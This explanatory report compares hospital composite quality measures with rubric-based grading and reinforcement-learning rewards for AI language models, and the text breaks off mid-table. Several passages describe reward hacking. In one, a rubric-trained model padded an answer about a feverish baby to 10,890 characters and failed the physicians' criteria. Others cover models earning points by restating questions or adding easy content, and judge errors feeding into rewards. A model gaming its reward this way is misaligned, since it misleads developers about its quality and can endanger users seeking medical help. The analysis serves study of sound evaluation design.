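# What clinical composite quality measures teach about scoring AI answers on many criteria

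## Scoring on many criteria in hospitals and in AI

A composite measure is a single score that combines several judgments of quality. Health systems use composites to rate hospitals and clinics. A hospital treats thousands of patients who each need several things done, and the composite combines the yes-or-no results into one figure. In the past few years, AI developers have begun to grade and train language models similarly, with a list of requirements for each question and a formula that turns the results into a score. In both fields, each requirement is called a criterion, which a patient's care or a model's answer either meets or fails, and the formula is called the aggregation rule. Hospitals have used such rules for about two decades, long enough to learn how people respond when money depends on the score.

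### Measures of care

*Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), sorts measures into three kinds. Structural measures describe what a provider has, such as electronic medical records. Process measures describe what a provider does for patients, and outcome measures describe what then happens to the patients' health.

AHRQ's *Using Measures to Evaluate Care*, written for the public, explains that a patient who enters the hospital with a heart attack should get aspirin and a beta-blocker (a drug that slows the heart). A process measure for either drug is the percentage of such patients who got it. AHRQ's *NQMC Measure Domain Definitions* requires evidence that the process being measured has led to better outcomes, since otherwise a high percentage would show only that a hospital often carries out the process.

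A patient is eligible for a process measure if the measure applies to that patient. For example, a measure of cholesterol-lowering prescriptions for people with stable coronary artery disease applies only to patients with that disease. Eligible patients form the denominator of the percentage score, and those who received the service form the numerator. Some patients who fit the general description are left out because the treatment would harm them or for some other accepted reason. CMS's *MSSP 2024 Reporting*, a set of instructions for providers in one Medicare program, therefore has them identify the eligible population first and then the results, along with any exclusions and exceptions. If a hospital has 200 heart attack patients and 20 have a recorded reason to avoid aspirin, 180 are eligible. If 171 of those 180 get aspirin, the hospital scores 95 percent.

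Outcome measures, such as the death rate after surgery and the rate of infections that patients catch in the hospital, track results that patients care about. But an outcome has many causes, and the provider controls only some of them. A hospital that accepts sicker patients will have more deaths, however good its surgeons are. Statisticians try to correct for this with risk adjustment, a mathematical model of how patients' characteristics affect their results, but AHRQ describes the science as still evolving and warns of misleading reports. Most of the measures in public reports are process measures, such as the percentage of patients given aspirin. They avoid much of this difficulty because a hospital largely controls whether it gives the aspirin, but they cannot directly show whether patients lived longer.

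### Why payers wanted one number

Medicare is the US public insurance program for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs it, uses quality data in two ways. In public reporting, the agency publishes each provider's results so that patients can compare them and poor performers have a reason to improve. In pay for performance, a payer (an insurer or a government) ties part of a provider's payment to its results. CMS lists programs of both kinds, including a Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program and a Quality Incentive Program for the treatment of kidney failure.

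Both uses create a demand for a single number. A family choosing a hospital cannot easily weigh thirty percentages against one another, and a payment formula has to produce one amount. CMS recommends composites for these two purposes because they condense several components into one summary of performance. CMS's *Measure Types* adds that people outside quality management can follow a composite more easily, and that a sound method of combination can make the result more precise. It also notes that a composite can hide differences among its parts, particularly when the parts are not published.

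Optimal Diabetes Care, a composite that CMS uses, has four criteria for every patient (blood sugar, blood pressure, statin use and not using tobacco) and a fifth, daily aspirin or a similar drug, for patients who also have ischemic vascular disease (poor blood flow through narrowed arteries). A payer can see from a clinic's overall rate how often patients met every criterion that applied to them, but the clinic has to look at the components to find out whether tobacco or blood pressure is holding the rate down.

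### Rubrics for AI answers

Developers of language models face a similar problem whenever an answer has no single correct form. Advice to a worried patient, for example, may be accurate but incomplete, or complete but impossible to follow, so a program can't check it the way it checks the solution to an equation. One response is to grade the answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often with weights. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement, where they served to make teachers' implicit standards explicit and repeatable. For AI answers, another AI model, called the judge, usually decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

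*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical rubrics, includes a typical case from its training data. A patient reports neck pain and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what the cause could be. The rubric has 32 criteria. The table shows four of them with their real weights, along with the verdicts a judge might return on two imaginary answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
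|---|---|---|---|
| States that the pain follows a car accident | 8 | met | not met |
| Avoids a single certain diagnosis | 9 | met | met |
| Lists concrete urgent warning signs | 10 | not met | met |
| Describes whiplash or neck strain as common after a collision | 7 | met | not met |
| Points earned, out of 34 | | 24 | 19 |
| Score | | 0.71 | 0.56 |

Answer A wins comfortably, although it never tells the reader which symptoms call for an ambulance. The criterion on warning signs has the largest weight of the four, but not enough to change the result. In the full rubric, whose weights add up to 233, an answer that misses this criterion loses about 4 percent of the total. An answer that ignored the emergency altogether would lose more, because a group of criteria on emergency recognition is worth 59 points. But each criterion is scored separately, so an answer can make up for points lost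 on one with points earned on others.

In the same study, the judge must give a strict yes-or-no verdict on each criterion independently, with no explanation. It reads the whole list at once, whereas in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) a judge model receives a separate query for each criterion. Weights can also be negative. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a project on decisions about hospital inpatients, criteria carry from minus 10 to plus 10 points, and an answer that mentions the wrong medication might lose 5.

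Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a large benchmark of medical conversations. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI models draft 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. This is far cheaper, but the quality of the criteria then depends on the reference answer and the model that drafts them.

### From grade to reward

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare models. When each question has a rubric, a model's grade is usually its average score across the set. Used this way, the score does not affect the model. It resembles a hospital's published rating, except that a hospital can respond to its rating.

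Developers can also use the same number to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a number called the reward for each one, and changes so as to produce more answers like those with high rewards. This method has had its clearest successes in mathematics and programming, where a known solution or a set of tests shows whether an answer is correct. Rubrics extend the method to open-ended questions, because the judge's verdicts can be combined into a number for any answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that training then depends strongly on the quality of the judge. Like the payment formula, the usual training method reduces all the criteria to a single number, however many the rubric has.

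Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model in medicine and science by repeating a short cycle. The model wrote 16 answers to a question, and a judge scored each one using that question's rubric. The training algorithm then adjusted the model's internal settings to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If the group averages 0.60, Answer A from the table, at 0.71, becomes more likely, and Answer B, at 0.56, becomes less likely. If all 16 answers score the same, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

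*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used 300 steps, with 64 questions per step and 8 answers to each question, or 153,600 answers in one training run. With 20 to 30 criteria in a typical rubric, the judge returns between three and five million verdicts. No panel of physicians could do that work, so in practice rubric training needs an automatic judge, and the judge's habitual errors enter the reward repeatedly.

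Large developers use the method too. In its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek says it stopped using conventional reward models, which learn a score from human ratings, for tasks that are hard to verify. It instead uses rubric-guided data and has the model that writes the answers judge them too. Training improves both abilities together.

Experiments often use scores both to reward a model during training and to grade it afterwards. *Rubricon* (2026), for instance, trains a model on machine-written rubrics and then grades it on other questions with expert-written rubrics. This is a better test than grading the model on the rubrics it was trained on. But the same judge model did the scoring in both stages, so a model that had learned to score well with that judge would also have an advantage in the final grading.

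### Three families of rules, and the question they raise

Most of the aggregation rules in this report are of three kinds. All-or-none scoring counts a case as a success only if it meets every criterion that applies. Opportunity scoring divides the total number of criteria met across all cases by the total number that applied. A weighted composite is a sum or average in which some criteria count for more than others, as in the table above.

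Rubric training mostly relies on weighted sums, but all-or-none scoring has a place in AI as well. On the benchmark in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), a model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion, and the strongest model tested passed 40.4 percent of the tasks. The choice of rule can change the apparent size of an improvement. In a small training run on instruction-following, *Autorubric* (2026) reports that the average rubric score on 81 validation questions rose from 0.756 to 0.795, a gain of about 5 percent. The number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, a gain of 43 percent. (Both figures probably flatter the method a little, because the same 81 questions served to choose which version of the model to keep.)

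A poor scoring rule does limited damage when the score only describes performance, but it can do more when a hospital's income or a model's training depends on the score. The hospital in the earlier example had 180 eligible heart attack patients, nine of whom got no aspirin. It can reach 100 percent by giving aspirin to every eligible patient in future. It can also get there by recording, for each of the nine, a reason why aspirin was unsuitable, which cuts the denominator to 171 without changing anyone's care. Raising a score without the improvement it should reflect is called gaming, or reward hacking when a trained model does it.

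A model can add text to its answer, though it cannot remove a criterion from its rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained a model on weighted sums. Given the message "My baby has a fever," that model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the message, one of which concerns wordiness that could distract the user from seeking emergency care. Training on a rubric does not always cause padding, since answers in the *Autorubric* run became a third shorter as their scores rose. When people or models work to raise a score, how do care and answers change, and how much of the change depends on the rule that combines the criteria?

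## What each scoring rule pays for

A hospital or model under pressure to raise its score tends to make the changes that raise it most for the least effort. So it matters how much the score rises when one more case meets one more criterion. Formulas that look nearly the same can differ widely in this.

### Six ways to combine the same verdicts

Suppose a clinic has three heart attack patients and four criteria: aspirin, a beta-blocker, a statin and advice to stop smoking. All four apply to the first patient, a smoker, who gets the three drugs but no advice. Only aspirin and the beta-blocker apply to the second, who gets just the aspirin. Only aspirin applies to the third, who gets it.

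In the formulas below, N is the number of patients and K is the number of criteria. For each patient i, aᵢ is the number of criteria that apply and mᵢ is how many of them the patient's care meets. For each criterion j, Aⱼ is the number of patients to whom it applies and Mⱼ is how many of them receive care that meets it. In the last row, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and sⱼ is 1 if the case meets it and 0 if not.

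| Rule | Formula | Clinic's score |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity scoring | Σmᵢ ÷ Σaᵢ | 71% |
| Patient average | (1/N) × Σ(mᵢ ÷ aᵢ) | 75% |
| Measure average | (1/K) × Σ(Mⱼ ÷ Aⱼ) | 62.5% |
| All-or-none | (number of patients with mᵢ = aᵢ) ÷ N | 33% |
| 70% standard | (number of patients with mᵢ ÷ aᵢ ≥ 0.7) ÷ N | 67% |
| Weighted sum | Σwⱼsⱼ ÷ Σwⱼ for each case, then averaged over cases | 64%, if the advice is worth 4 points and each drug 1 |

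*Composite measures of quality of health care* (Kara, Valentin and colleagues, 2022) reviews 145 studies that combined process measures, and defines the first five rules. It includes the patient average as a form of opportunity scoring. Under that wider definition, opportunity scoring with equal weights was the most common choice, used in 86 studies, while 48 used all-or-none. Researchers gave a reason for their choice of rule in only 36 of the studies.

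The three averages agree whenever every criterion applies to every patient. Otherwise they weight patients differently. A patient average counts each patient equally. Opportunity scoring gives more weight to patients who need more done, and the smoker accounts for four of the clinic's seven opportunities. A measure average counts each criterion equally, however few patients it applies to. One missed conversation about smoking therefore lowers the clinic's score by 25 points under a measure average, 14 under opportunity scoring and 8 under a patient average.

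The 70% standard relaxes all-or-none scoring, but more for some patients than for others. A patient with ten applicable criteria can miss three and still pass, a patient with five can miss one, and a patient with two cannot miss any.

Some AI rubrics also include negative weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the usual formula, which divides an answer's points after deductions by the sum of the positive weights, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. Once an answer's deductions outweigh the points it earned, its score is 0 and further faults don't lower it.

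### Equal weights, unequal incentives

*Composite Measures of Health Care Provider Performance* (Shwartz, Restuccia and Rosen, 2015) shows with a small example that equal weights are not neutral. A hospital has three types of adverse event. Type A affects 20 of the 100 patients at risk, type B affects 40 of 60, and type C affects 20 of 40. The table gives the composite, where lower is better, at the start and after the hospital prevents ten events of one type.

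| | Equal weights | Opportunity weights | Numerator weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.456 | 0.400 | 0.508 |
| Ten fewer type A events | 0.422 | 0.350 | 0.538 |
| Ten fewer type B events | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.414 |
| Ten fewer type C events | 0.372 | 0.350 | 0.474 |

Under equal weights, the composite is the average of the three rates. Preventing one type A event lowers the type A rate by 1/100 and the composite by 1/300. Preventing one type C event lowers the composite by 1/120, two and a half times as much, only because fewer patients are at risk of it. The hospital gets the same credit for preventing ten type A events, six type B events or four type C events. Under opportunity weights, the composite is the number of events divided by the number of patients at risk, both summed across the three types, so preventing an event of any type lowers it by 1/200.

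Numerator weights, which weight each type of event by its share of all events, can make a hospital's composite worse when its care improves. When the hospital prevents ten type A events, type B's share of the remaining events, and therefore its weight, rises from 0.50 to 0.57. Since type B has the highest rate, the composite gets worse.

AHRQ used numerator weights in PSI-90, its composite of patient safety indicators. It calculated the weights from all hospitals' data combined, so one hospital's improvement could hardly shift them, but common events still dominated the composite. The original version weighted pressure ulcers 18 times as heavily as hip fractures after surgery (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2019, *The problem with composite indicators*), without accounting for how much harm each does.

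The comparison between equal and opportunity weights assumes, as Shwartz and colleagues state, that preventing one event costs about the same whatever its type. That is plausible when staff prevent events patient by patient, but a redesigned procedure is more likely to cut every type by a similar percentage. If a hospital can halve any one type of event for the same cost, it gains most under opportunity weights by halving type B, which lowers the composite by 0.10, compared with 0.05 for type A or C.

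An equal incentive to prevent each event also doesn't make sense if one type is a rash and another is a death. Opportunity weights reflect how many patients are at risk, but they don't measure harm. Expert weights can account for harm, but they need a justification that many schemes lack. England's National Health Service decided not to weight the questions in its patient experience score because it had no robust evidence for any particular weights. Barclay and colleagues object that it had no such evidence for equal weights either.

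Even an explicit weight can mislead, because how much an improvement raises the composite also depends on the measure's scale. Analysts often put measures on a common scale by converting each one to a z score, which is a hospital's distance from the average hospital in standard deviations. In another example from Shwartz and colleagues, two processes have equal weights, but the standard deviation across hospitals is 8 percentage points for the first and 16 for the second. To raise its composite by half a unit, a hospital must improve by 8 points on the first process or 16 on the second.

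### The argument for all-or-none

All averages give credit for incomplete care. Thomas Nolan, a statistician, and Donald Berwick, a physician, argued against this in a 2006 commentary, *All-or-None Measurement Raises the Bar on Performance*. They preferred to count the patients who got all the care that the evidence supports, because getting all of it is in a patient's interest. They also thought this rule would direct attention to whole systems of care, since no single clinician can ensure that a patient gets every step. The rule also leaves room for improvement when an average is already near its maximum. If a hospital carries out each of five steps for 95 percent of patients, and misses are independent of one another, its average is 95 percent but only 77 percent of its patients get all five.

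In the article's example, a provider completes each of four steps for 98 percent of patients and a fifth step for 60 percent. For 100 patients, that is 452 of 500 steps (the article misprints this as 442), so opportunity scoring gives 90.4 percent. The all-or-none score is at most 60 percent, because 40 patients missed the fifth step, and it is lower if any of the other 60 missed another step.

Nolan and Berwick set three conditions for the rule: a set should have about four to eight items, the value of each item should be beyond dispute, and the provider must be able to measure each one well. Kara and colleagues say the rule suits cases where steps interact, so that completing only some of them does not produce the result, and cases where providers already carry out each step so often that partial credit can no longer distinguish between providers.

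In *All-or-None Measurement of Health Care Quality—Reply*, published in July 2006, Nolan and Berwick answered letters objecting to the commentary. One correspondent, Van Matre, imagined three people with diabetes who each need five things. Patient A gets all five, patient B gets almost all and patient C gets none, yet all-or-none scoring treats B and C alike. Nolan and Berwick agreed that their example would not help anyone compare B with C. They wrote that they had wanted to show the difference between A and B, and that a set with other elements, such as access to affordable care, would suit the comparison with C. Their answer is fair as a point about measurement, but it is weaker when payment depends on the score. A clinic that brings patient C from none to four of the five elements has probably done more good than one that supplies patient B's last element, but all-or-none scoring credits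 only the second clinic.

Another correspondent, Chelmowski, pointed out that a foot examination due within 12 months counts as missed whether it is a week or several years late. Nolan and Berwick replied that turning a length of time into a yes or no loses information however the results are then combined. They advised choosing criteria that are naturally yes-or-no, such as whether a doctor prescribed a needed drug. They are right about where the information is lost, but the scoring rule affects how much a late examination lowers the patient's score, which falls by one fifth under a patient average and to zero under all-or-none.

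Clinicians also wrote that they were already trying as hard as they could. Nolan and Berwick answered that "trying harder is not the answer," and that failures on a set of good measures should make organizations responsible for giving clinicians better support.

*All-or-Nothing Treatment Targets Make Bad Performance Measures* (2007), a well-known editorial by the physician Rodney Hayward, criticizes cut-offs on single measures, although its title suggests that it attacks the rule just described. Its main examples are the targets of blood pressure below 130/80 and A1C (a measure of average blood sugar) below 7 percent for people with diabetes. Under the blood pressure target, a patient with naturally low blood pressure counts as well treated, while one with severe hypertension may take four drugs, benefit greatly and still count as a failure. The A1C target can also reward a clinic more for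 giving new drugs to patients at 6.7 to 7.7 percent than to patients at 8 to 9 percent, who are the better candidates for them.

Hayward's objection still matters for all-or-none composites, because many of them, including Optimal Diabetes Care, contain such cut-offs. When a patient meets every other criterion, a few points of blood pressure can determine whether the clinic gets any credit for that patient. Hayward notes that among people with diabetes aged 65 and over whose upper reading is above 130, about a third already have a lower reading under 70. For that third, more treatment may increase the risk of death from heart disease.

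### What one more criterion earns

Suppose the provider in Nolan and Berwick's example performs the weak step for 70 percent of patients instead of 60. The table shows the effect under each rule, assuming each step is missed independently of the others.

| Rule | Weak step at 60% | Weak step at 70% | Gain in points (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity scoring, patient average or measure average | 90.4 | 92.4 | 2.0 |
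| Weighted sum, with the weak step counting triple | 81.7 | 86.0 | 4.3 |
| 70% standard (four of five steps) | 96.8 | 97.5 | 0.8 |
| All-or-none | 55.3 | 64.6 | 9.2 |

The same improvement in care raises the score about twelve times as much under all-or-none as under the 70% standard. A short derivation shows why the rules differ. Let pⱼ be the probability that a case meets criterion j. The expected weighted sum is Σwⱼpⱼ ÷ Σwⱼ. If the probability for one criterion rises by d, the expected score rises by d times that criterion's share of the total weight. That share is the same however hard the criterion is and however the case does on the other criteria.

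Under all-or-none, the expected score is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. If one probability rises by d, the score rises by d times the product of the others. That product is the chance that the case meets every other criterion, and so the chance that this criterion decides the result. It is 0.98⁴, or 0.92, for the weak step and 0.98³ × 0.60, or 0.56, for each strong step. The same increase in probability always raises the score most for the criterion that a provider meets least often, because the product of the others leaves out the smallest factor. Under the 70% standard, the gain is again d times the chance that the criterion decides the result. The weak step decides it only for patients who got exactly three of the other four steps, who make up just 7.5 percent of patients.

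An all-or-none score gives little credit for improvement to a provider that does badly on every step. If each of the five steps reaches only half of the patients, about 3 percent of patients get all five, and raising one step to 60 percent adds only 0.6 points to the score. An average would rise by 2 points. The problem can be worse in AI training, because a model learns nothing from a group of answers with equal scores. If a model has a 50 percent chance of meeting each of five criteria, all 16 of its answers to a question will fail an all-or-none test about 60 percent of the time. With ten criteria, this happens 98 percent of the time.

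A fixed share has a different drawback, which is that it can reward an easy criterion as much as a hard one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of two criteria for a medical answer: a correct decision about how urgently the patient needs care, and a reminder to stay hydrated. If the weights are equal, both earn the same reward, even though the decision takes clinical reasoning and the reminder takes one sentence.

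Suppose, for example, that a model gets the decision right in 50 percent of answers and includes the reminder in 20 percent. Under either rule, the model gains most at first by always including the reminder. After that, improving the decision from 50 to 60 percent adds 5 points under the sum, the same as before. Under all-or-none scoring it adds 10 points, up from 2, because every answer now includes the reminder. Only the hard criterion is then left to improve under all-or-none scoring, whereas a sum over 30 criteria nearly always includes another easy one.

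A scoring rule can also combine the two. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, and the score is the sum of the groups' points. Under this rule, meeting a criterion raises the expected score by its group's share of the weight times the product of the probabilities of meeting the group's other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a reward of this kind, and a later section describes the results.

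All these figures assume independence, but in practice missed steps tend to cluster in the same patients. Whatever the pattern, the all-or-none score in Nolan and Berwick's example must lie between 52 percent, if no patient misses more than one step, and 60 percent, if everyone who misses a strong step also misses the weak one. Clustering also means that a clinic's gains depend on which patients it chooses to help, which the formula leaves out. If the clinic provides the weak step to ten more patients who already have the other four, its score rises by the full 10 points, but if those patients are also missing one or two others, its score does not change. A payer who uses all-or-none scoring therefore rewards work on patients whose care is nearly complete, but not the first steps for patients who have had the least care.

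### How a conjunction magnifies error

Nolan and Berwick's demand for a few well-measured items has a basis in arithmetic. A criterion can be marked as failed even though the care or answer met it, for example because a nurse forgot to record a drug or the AI judge overlooked a sentence. Suppose each criterion that a case meets has an independent 3 percent chance of being marked as failed. If the score is an average over the criteria, a flawless case gets about 97 percent, however long the list is. Under all-or-none scoring, it passes only if every verdict is right, which becomes less likely as the list grows.

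| Number of criteria | Chance that a flawless case passes |
|---|---|
| 4 | 89% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 40% |

Rubrics for medical answers often reach 30 criteria, and at that length a perfect answer is more likely to fail than to pass. For it to pass 95 percent of the time, the grader would have to wrongly fail it on each criterion less than 0.2 percent of the time. With ten criteria, a rate of 0.5 percent would be low enough.

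All-or-none scoring also makes the opposite error, passing a bad answer, rarer. If an answer fails one criterion out of ten, and the judge also wrongly passes failed criteria 3 percent of the time, the answer passes only when the judge misses that failure and is right about the other nine, which happens about 2 percent of the time. All-or-none scoring therefore rejects many good answers and passes few bad ones, which may be a sensible trade for a safety check on a short list. On a long list with a fallible judge, many of the failures will be the judge's mistakes. If the errors cluster in the same cases, perhaps because one clinic keeps poor records, fewer flawless cases fail, but the wrongful failures are concentrated at that clinic.

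### Criteria as parts and criteria as signs

Whether partial credit makes sense also depends on how the criteria relate to quality. Shwartz and colleagues borrow a distinction from measurement theory between reflective and formative constructs. A reflective construct is a trait that exists apart from its measures and causes them. A student who is good at mathematics does well on mathematics tests, and an examiner can swap one test for another without changing what "good at mathematics" means. Measures of the same trait should correlate. A formative construct is made up of its measures. Socioeconomic status, for example, combines education, income, occupation and residence. These need not correlate closely, and dropping one changes what the term means.

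Shwartz and colleagues regard most health care composites as formative, because the measures in them usually correlate only weakly. Aspirin and advice on smoking, for example, each benefit a patient separately, so missing either one is a real loss. A reflective composite is more plausible within one area of care. For instance, patients' answers to four questions about nurses probably all depend on how well the nurses look after them.

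The distinction between formative and reflective constructs matters most when someone pays for the measures. A hospital improves a formative construct by improving the measures themselves, so paying for each one at least encourages the right kind of change. A reflective construct improves only when the underlying trait changes, and paying for signs of that trait encourages people to produce the signs alone. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives an extreme case. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina tried to improve their own performance rating by giving students answers to questions on the state's test of basic skills, so the marks no longer showed what the students knew.

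AI rubrics often mix the two kinds. In the car accident rubric described earlier, a list of urgent warning signs is part of good advice because the patient needs it. A statement that the pain followed the accident is mostly a sign that the model processed the question, since the patient already knows about the accident. A model that has learned to restate the question will earn the 8 points for that statement whether or not it uses the information.

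### Effort that no criterion measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study what happens to useful work that nobody can measure. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression so they could drill the skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that when a job has several tasks, incentive pay both motivates effort and shifts it from one task to another.

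Their model has a principal, who pays, and an agent, who divides effort among tasks. The agent's pay is αx + β, where x is measured performance, α is the rate of pay for it and β is a fixed sum. In one version the agent is a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. How tiring the builder finds the work depends only on the total effort, not on how it is divided between the tasks. The builder will do some work without any incentive, but the job is worthless to the homeowner if none of the effort goes to the unmeasured task.

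Under these assumptions, the best rate of pay for punctuality is zero. With a fixed wage, the builder does as much work as they would without an incentive and does not mind how it is divided, so the homeowner can ask for some of each task. With any positive rate, only time spent on punctuality earns money, so the builder puts every hour into it and the job loses its value. With a negative rate, the builder neglects punctuality and works less overall. This holds even if the builder does not mind risk, and however accurately the homeowner can measure punctuality.

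A conclusion this strong needs all of the assumptions. Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyze a more general case, in which the right rate of pay depends on whether effort on the measured task makes the other task harder or easier for the agent. The rate should be lower if drilling basic skills leaves a teacher with less energy for teaching higher-order thinking, and higher if students with sound basic skills are easier to teach to think, since paying for test scores then benefits both. They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person, under strong incentives, and the rest to another.

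Hospitals fit the model fairly well, since a nurse who is filling in a form is not talking to a patient. A language model does not get tired, so the counterpart of limited effort is less obvious. One counterpart is the reader's limited attention, since each sentence about an easy criterion makes the important advice harder to find. The good habits that a language model has before rubric training are a rough counterpart to unrewarded work, because the reward does not protect them if no criterion mentions them.

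Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that pay rises linearly with measured performance, as it does under a weighted sum. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, drop that assumption and consider activities that compete for the agent's effort but are worth most to the principal in combination. An agent who can choose will specialize in the easier activity, so the best contract reserves large rewards for success on several activities together, which is close to all-or-none scoring. The argument applies only when the activities are worth most together, as when a surgical team must both give an antibiotic and give it on time. It doesn't justify withholding partial credit when each activity helps on its own, as aspirin and advice on smoking do.

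Neither kind of contract can reward or punish what the principal does not observe. A typical medical rubric has no criterion against recommending a risky, unnecessary test, or against burying urgent advice under pages of other material. As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out, an answer that does either loses no points under a sum, and requiring it to meet all the same criteria does not change that.

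## The same patients scored under different rules

The effect of the scoring rule depends on how care varies among real patients and providers. Researchers can measure it by scoring one set of medical records under several rules and comparing the providers' rankings. The care is the same each time, so any change in a provider's rank comes from the rule.

### Five rules, two sets of family practices

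In *Combining Multiple Indicators of Clinical Quality* (2007), Reeves, Campbell and colleagues scored British family practices under all-or-none scoring, the 70% standard, opportunity scoring, the measure average and the patient average. Their first data set covered 1,178 patients at 16 practices, with 200 measures for 23 conditions. The second covered 3,285 patients at 60 practices and only three conditions: coronary heart disease, asthma and type 2 diabetes.

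In the first set, six of the 16 practices moved between the top and bottom quarters depending on the rule. Rankings changed even between rules that both give partial credit. Shwartz and colleagues report that nine practices (56 percent) moved by more than a quarter of the ranking when the patient average replaced the measure average.

The rules produced more similar rankings in the second set. Many of the correlations between rankings were above 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order, but those between all-or-none scoring and the other rules were only about 0.80. When rankings have no ties, a correlation of r means that providers' typical (root-mean-square) move between them is √((1 − r) ÷ 6) times the length of the list. Among 60 practices, that is about 8 places at a correlation of 0.90 and about 11 at 0.80.

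The number and variety of measures probably explain much of the difference between the two sets. The first had 200 measures and about 74 patients per practice, so many of the measures may have applied to only a few patients at each practice. When scores are averaged by measure, one missed step on a measure like that can move a practice several places. The second set covered only three common conditions, so each measure applied to more patients and the averages could diverge less. The first set also had only 16 practices, too few to tell how often such large changes in rank would occur elsewhere.

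Hospital rankings can be just as unstable. Jacobs, Goddard and Smith (2005), in *How robust are hospital ranks based on composite performance measures?*, built a composite for 117 English acute hospitals and used simulations to vary its construction. Subtle changes to the weights or the aggregation rule moved the most affected hospitals by almost half the league table. The scores were uncertain even without these changes, because much of the variation in the underlying measures was random and outside the hospitals' control.

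Geometric aggregation falls between a sum and all-or-none scoring. It multiplies the parts together, so one low part pulls down the overall score more than it would in a sum. *Quality of maternal obstetric and neonatal care in low-income countries* tried it on an index for 26 health facilities. Scores fell substantially, and some facilities' ranks changed a lot. Replacing yes-or-no criteria with graded ones caused no such large changes in rank.

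### Near the ceiling and near the floor

The scoring rules agreed most closely in heart attack care. *Comparison of composite measure methodologies for rewarding quality of care* (Eapen and colleagues, 2011) scored 194,245 patients on six process measures at 334 hospitals in an American Heart Association improvement program. Hospitals' scores under opportunity scoring and all-or-none scoring correlated at 0.98, and their ranks at 0.93. The median hospital scored 95.5 under opportunity scoring and 88.9 under all-or-none. The middle half of hospitals scored from 90.4 to 98.0 under the first rule and from 79.7 to 94.4 under the second, a range about twice as wide.

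When scores are this high, most patients who miss any step of care miss only one, so the number of patients with incomplete care is nearly proportional to the number of misses. All-or-none scoring is therefore likely to rank hospitals in nearly the same order as opportunity scoring, but with wider gaps between their scores. The wider gaps do not by themselves make good hospitals easier to tell from bad ones, because chance differences grow along with real ones.

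Another large study of heart attack care reached the opposite conclusion. *An evaluation of composite indicators of hospital acute myocardial infarction care* (Simms, Batin and colleagues, 2013) compared three scoring rules on 136,392 patients from 199 hospitals in a UK register. Two were the rules Eapen and colleagues used, and the third was opportunity scoring with each measure weighted by how strongly it was associated with patients' outcomes. According to Kara and colleagues, the choice of rule substantially changed the hospitals' ranks.

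The extra rule may account for some of the disagreement, but so may the choice of statistic. Even with a correlation of 0.93, a hospital typically moves 36 places out of 334 between the two rankings. Shwartz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked more than 3,200 hospitals on 15 process measures, first by opportunity scoring and then by a statistical model of underlying quality. The two rankings correlated at 0.92, yet about 20 percent of the hospitals in the top tenth under one method fell outside it under the other. A researcher interested in the general order could treat the methods as equivalent, but the choice between them could decide whether a hospital receives a bonus for being in the top tenth.

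At the low end of the scale, all-or-none scoring stops distinguishing between providers. Weng, Hess and Lipner (2011) used 63,869 charts from 2,822 physicians, about 23 patients each, to compare all-or-none scoring with an average of ten diabetes measures weighted by an expert panel. The average physician scored 0.71 on the weighted average and 0.10 on all-or-none. On all-or-none scoring, 982 physicians (35 percent) scored zero because none of their patients met all ten criteria.

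Those 982 physicians differed widely in the care they gave. On the weighted average, 619 were in the bottom 30% of all physicians, but 132 were in the top half. The two rules put mostly the same physicians at the top. Of the 282 physicians in the top 10% under all-or-none scoring, 200 were also in the top 10% on the weighted average and 63 were in the next 10%.

All-or-none scores barely rise when providers that do badly on every step improve, especially when there are as many as ten criteria. If misses are independent, a physician who goes from meeting each criterion 50 percent of the time to 60 percent raises their all-or-none score by only half a percentage point. Small samples worsen this floor effect. If 5 percent of a physician's patients meet all ten criteria in the long run, a sample of 23 will include none of them about 31 percent of the time, and the physician will score zero.

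Weng and colleagues also estimated each score's reliability, meaning how consistent it would be across different samples of patients. They drew 1,000 random samples from each physician's patients and found a reliability of 0.91 for the weighted average and 0.78 for all-or-none. Chance therefore accounted for 9 percent of the variation between physicians under the weighted average and 22 percent under all-or-none. If chance variation shrinks in proportion to the number of patients, all-or-none scoring would need nearly three times as many patients per physician to match the weighted average. The two scores also used different weights, so partial credit may not explain the whole gap. The many zeros, however, come from the all-or-none rule alone, and a payer could not use that score to find dangerously poor care.

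### Categories and cut-offs

Many programs turn a composite into a few categories, which adds another way for the result to change. *Concordance of Hospital Ranks and Category Ratings Using the Current Technical Specification* (Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos, 2022) recalculated CMS's star ratings for 3,339 US hospitals. The ratings combine 49 measures, grouped into five domains, and give each hospital one to five stars. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the method at a time.

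| Change to the method | Average move in rank, in percentile points | Hospitals with a different star rating |
|---|---|---|
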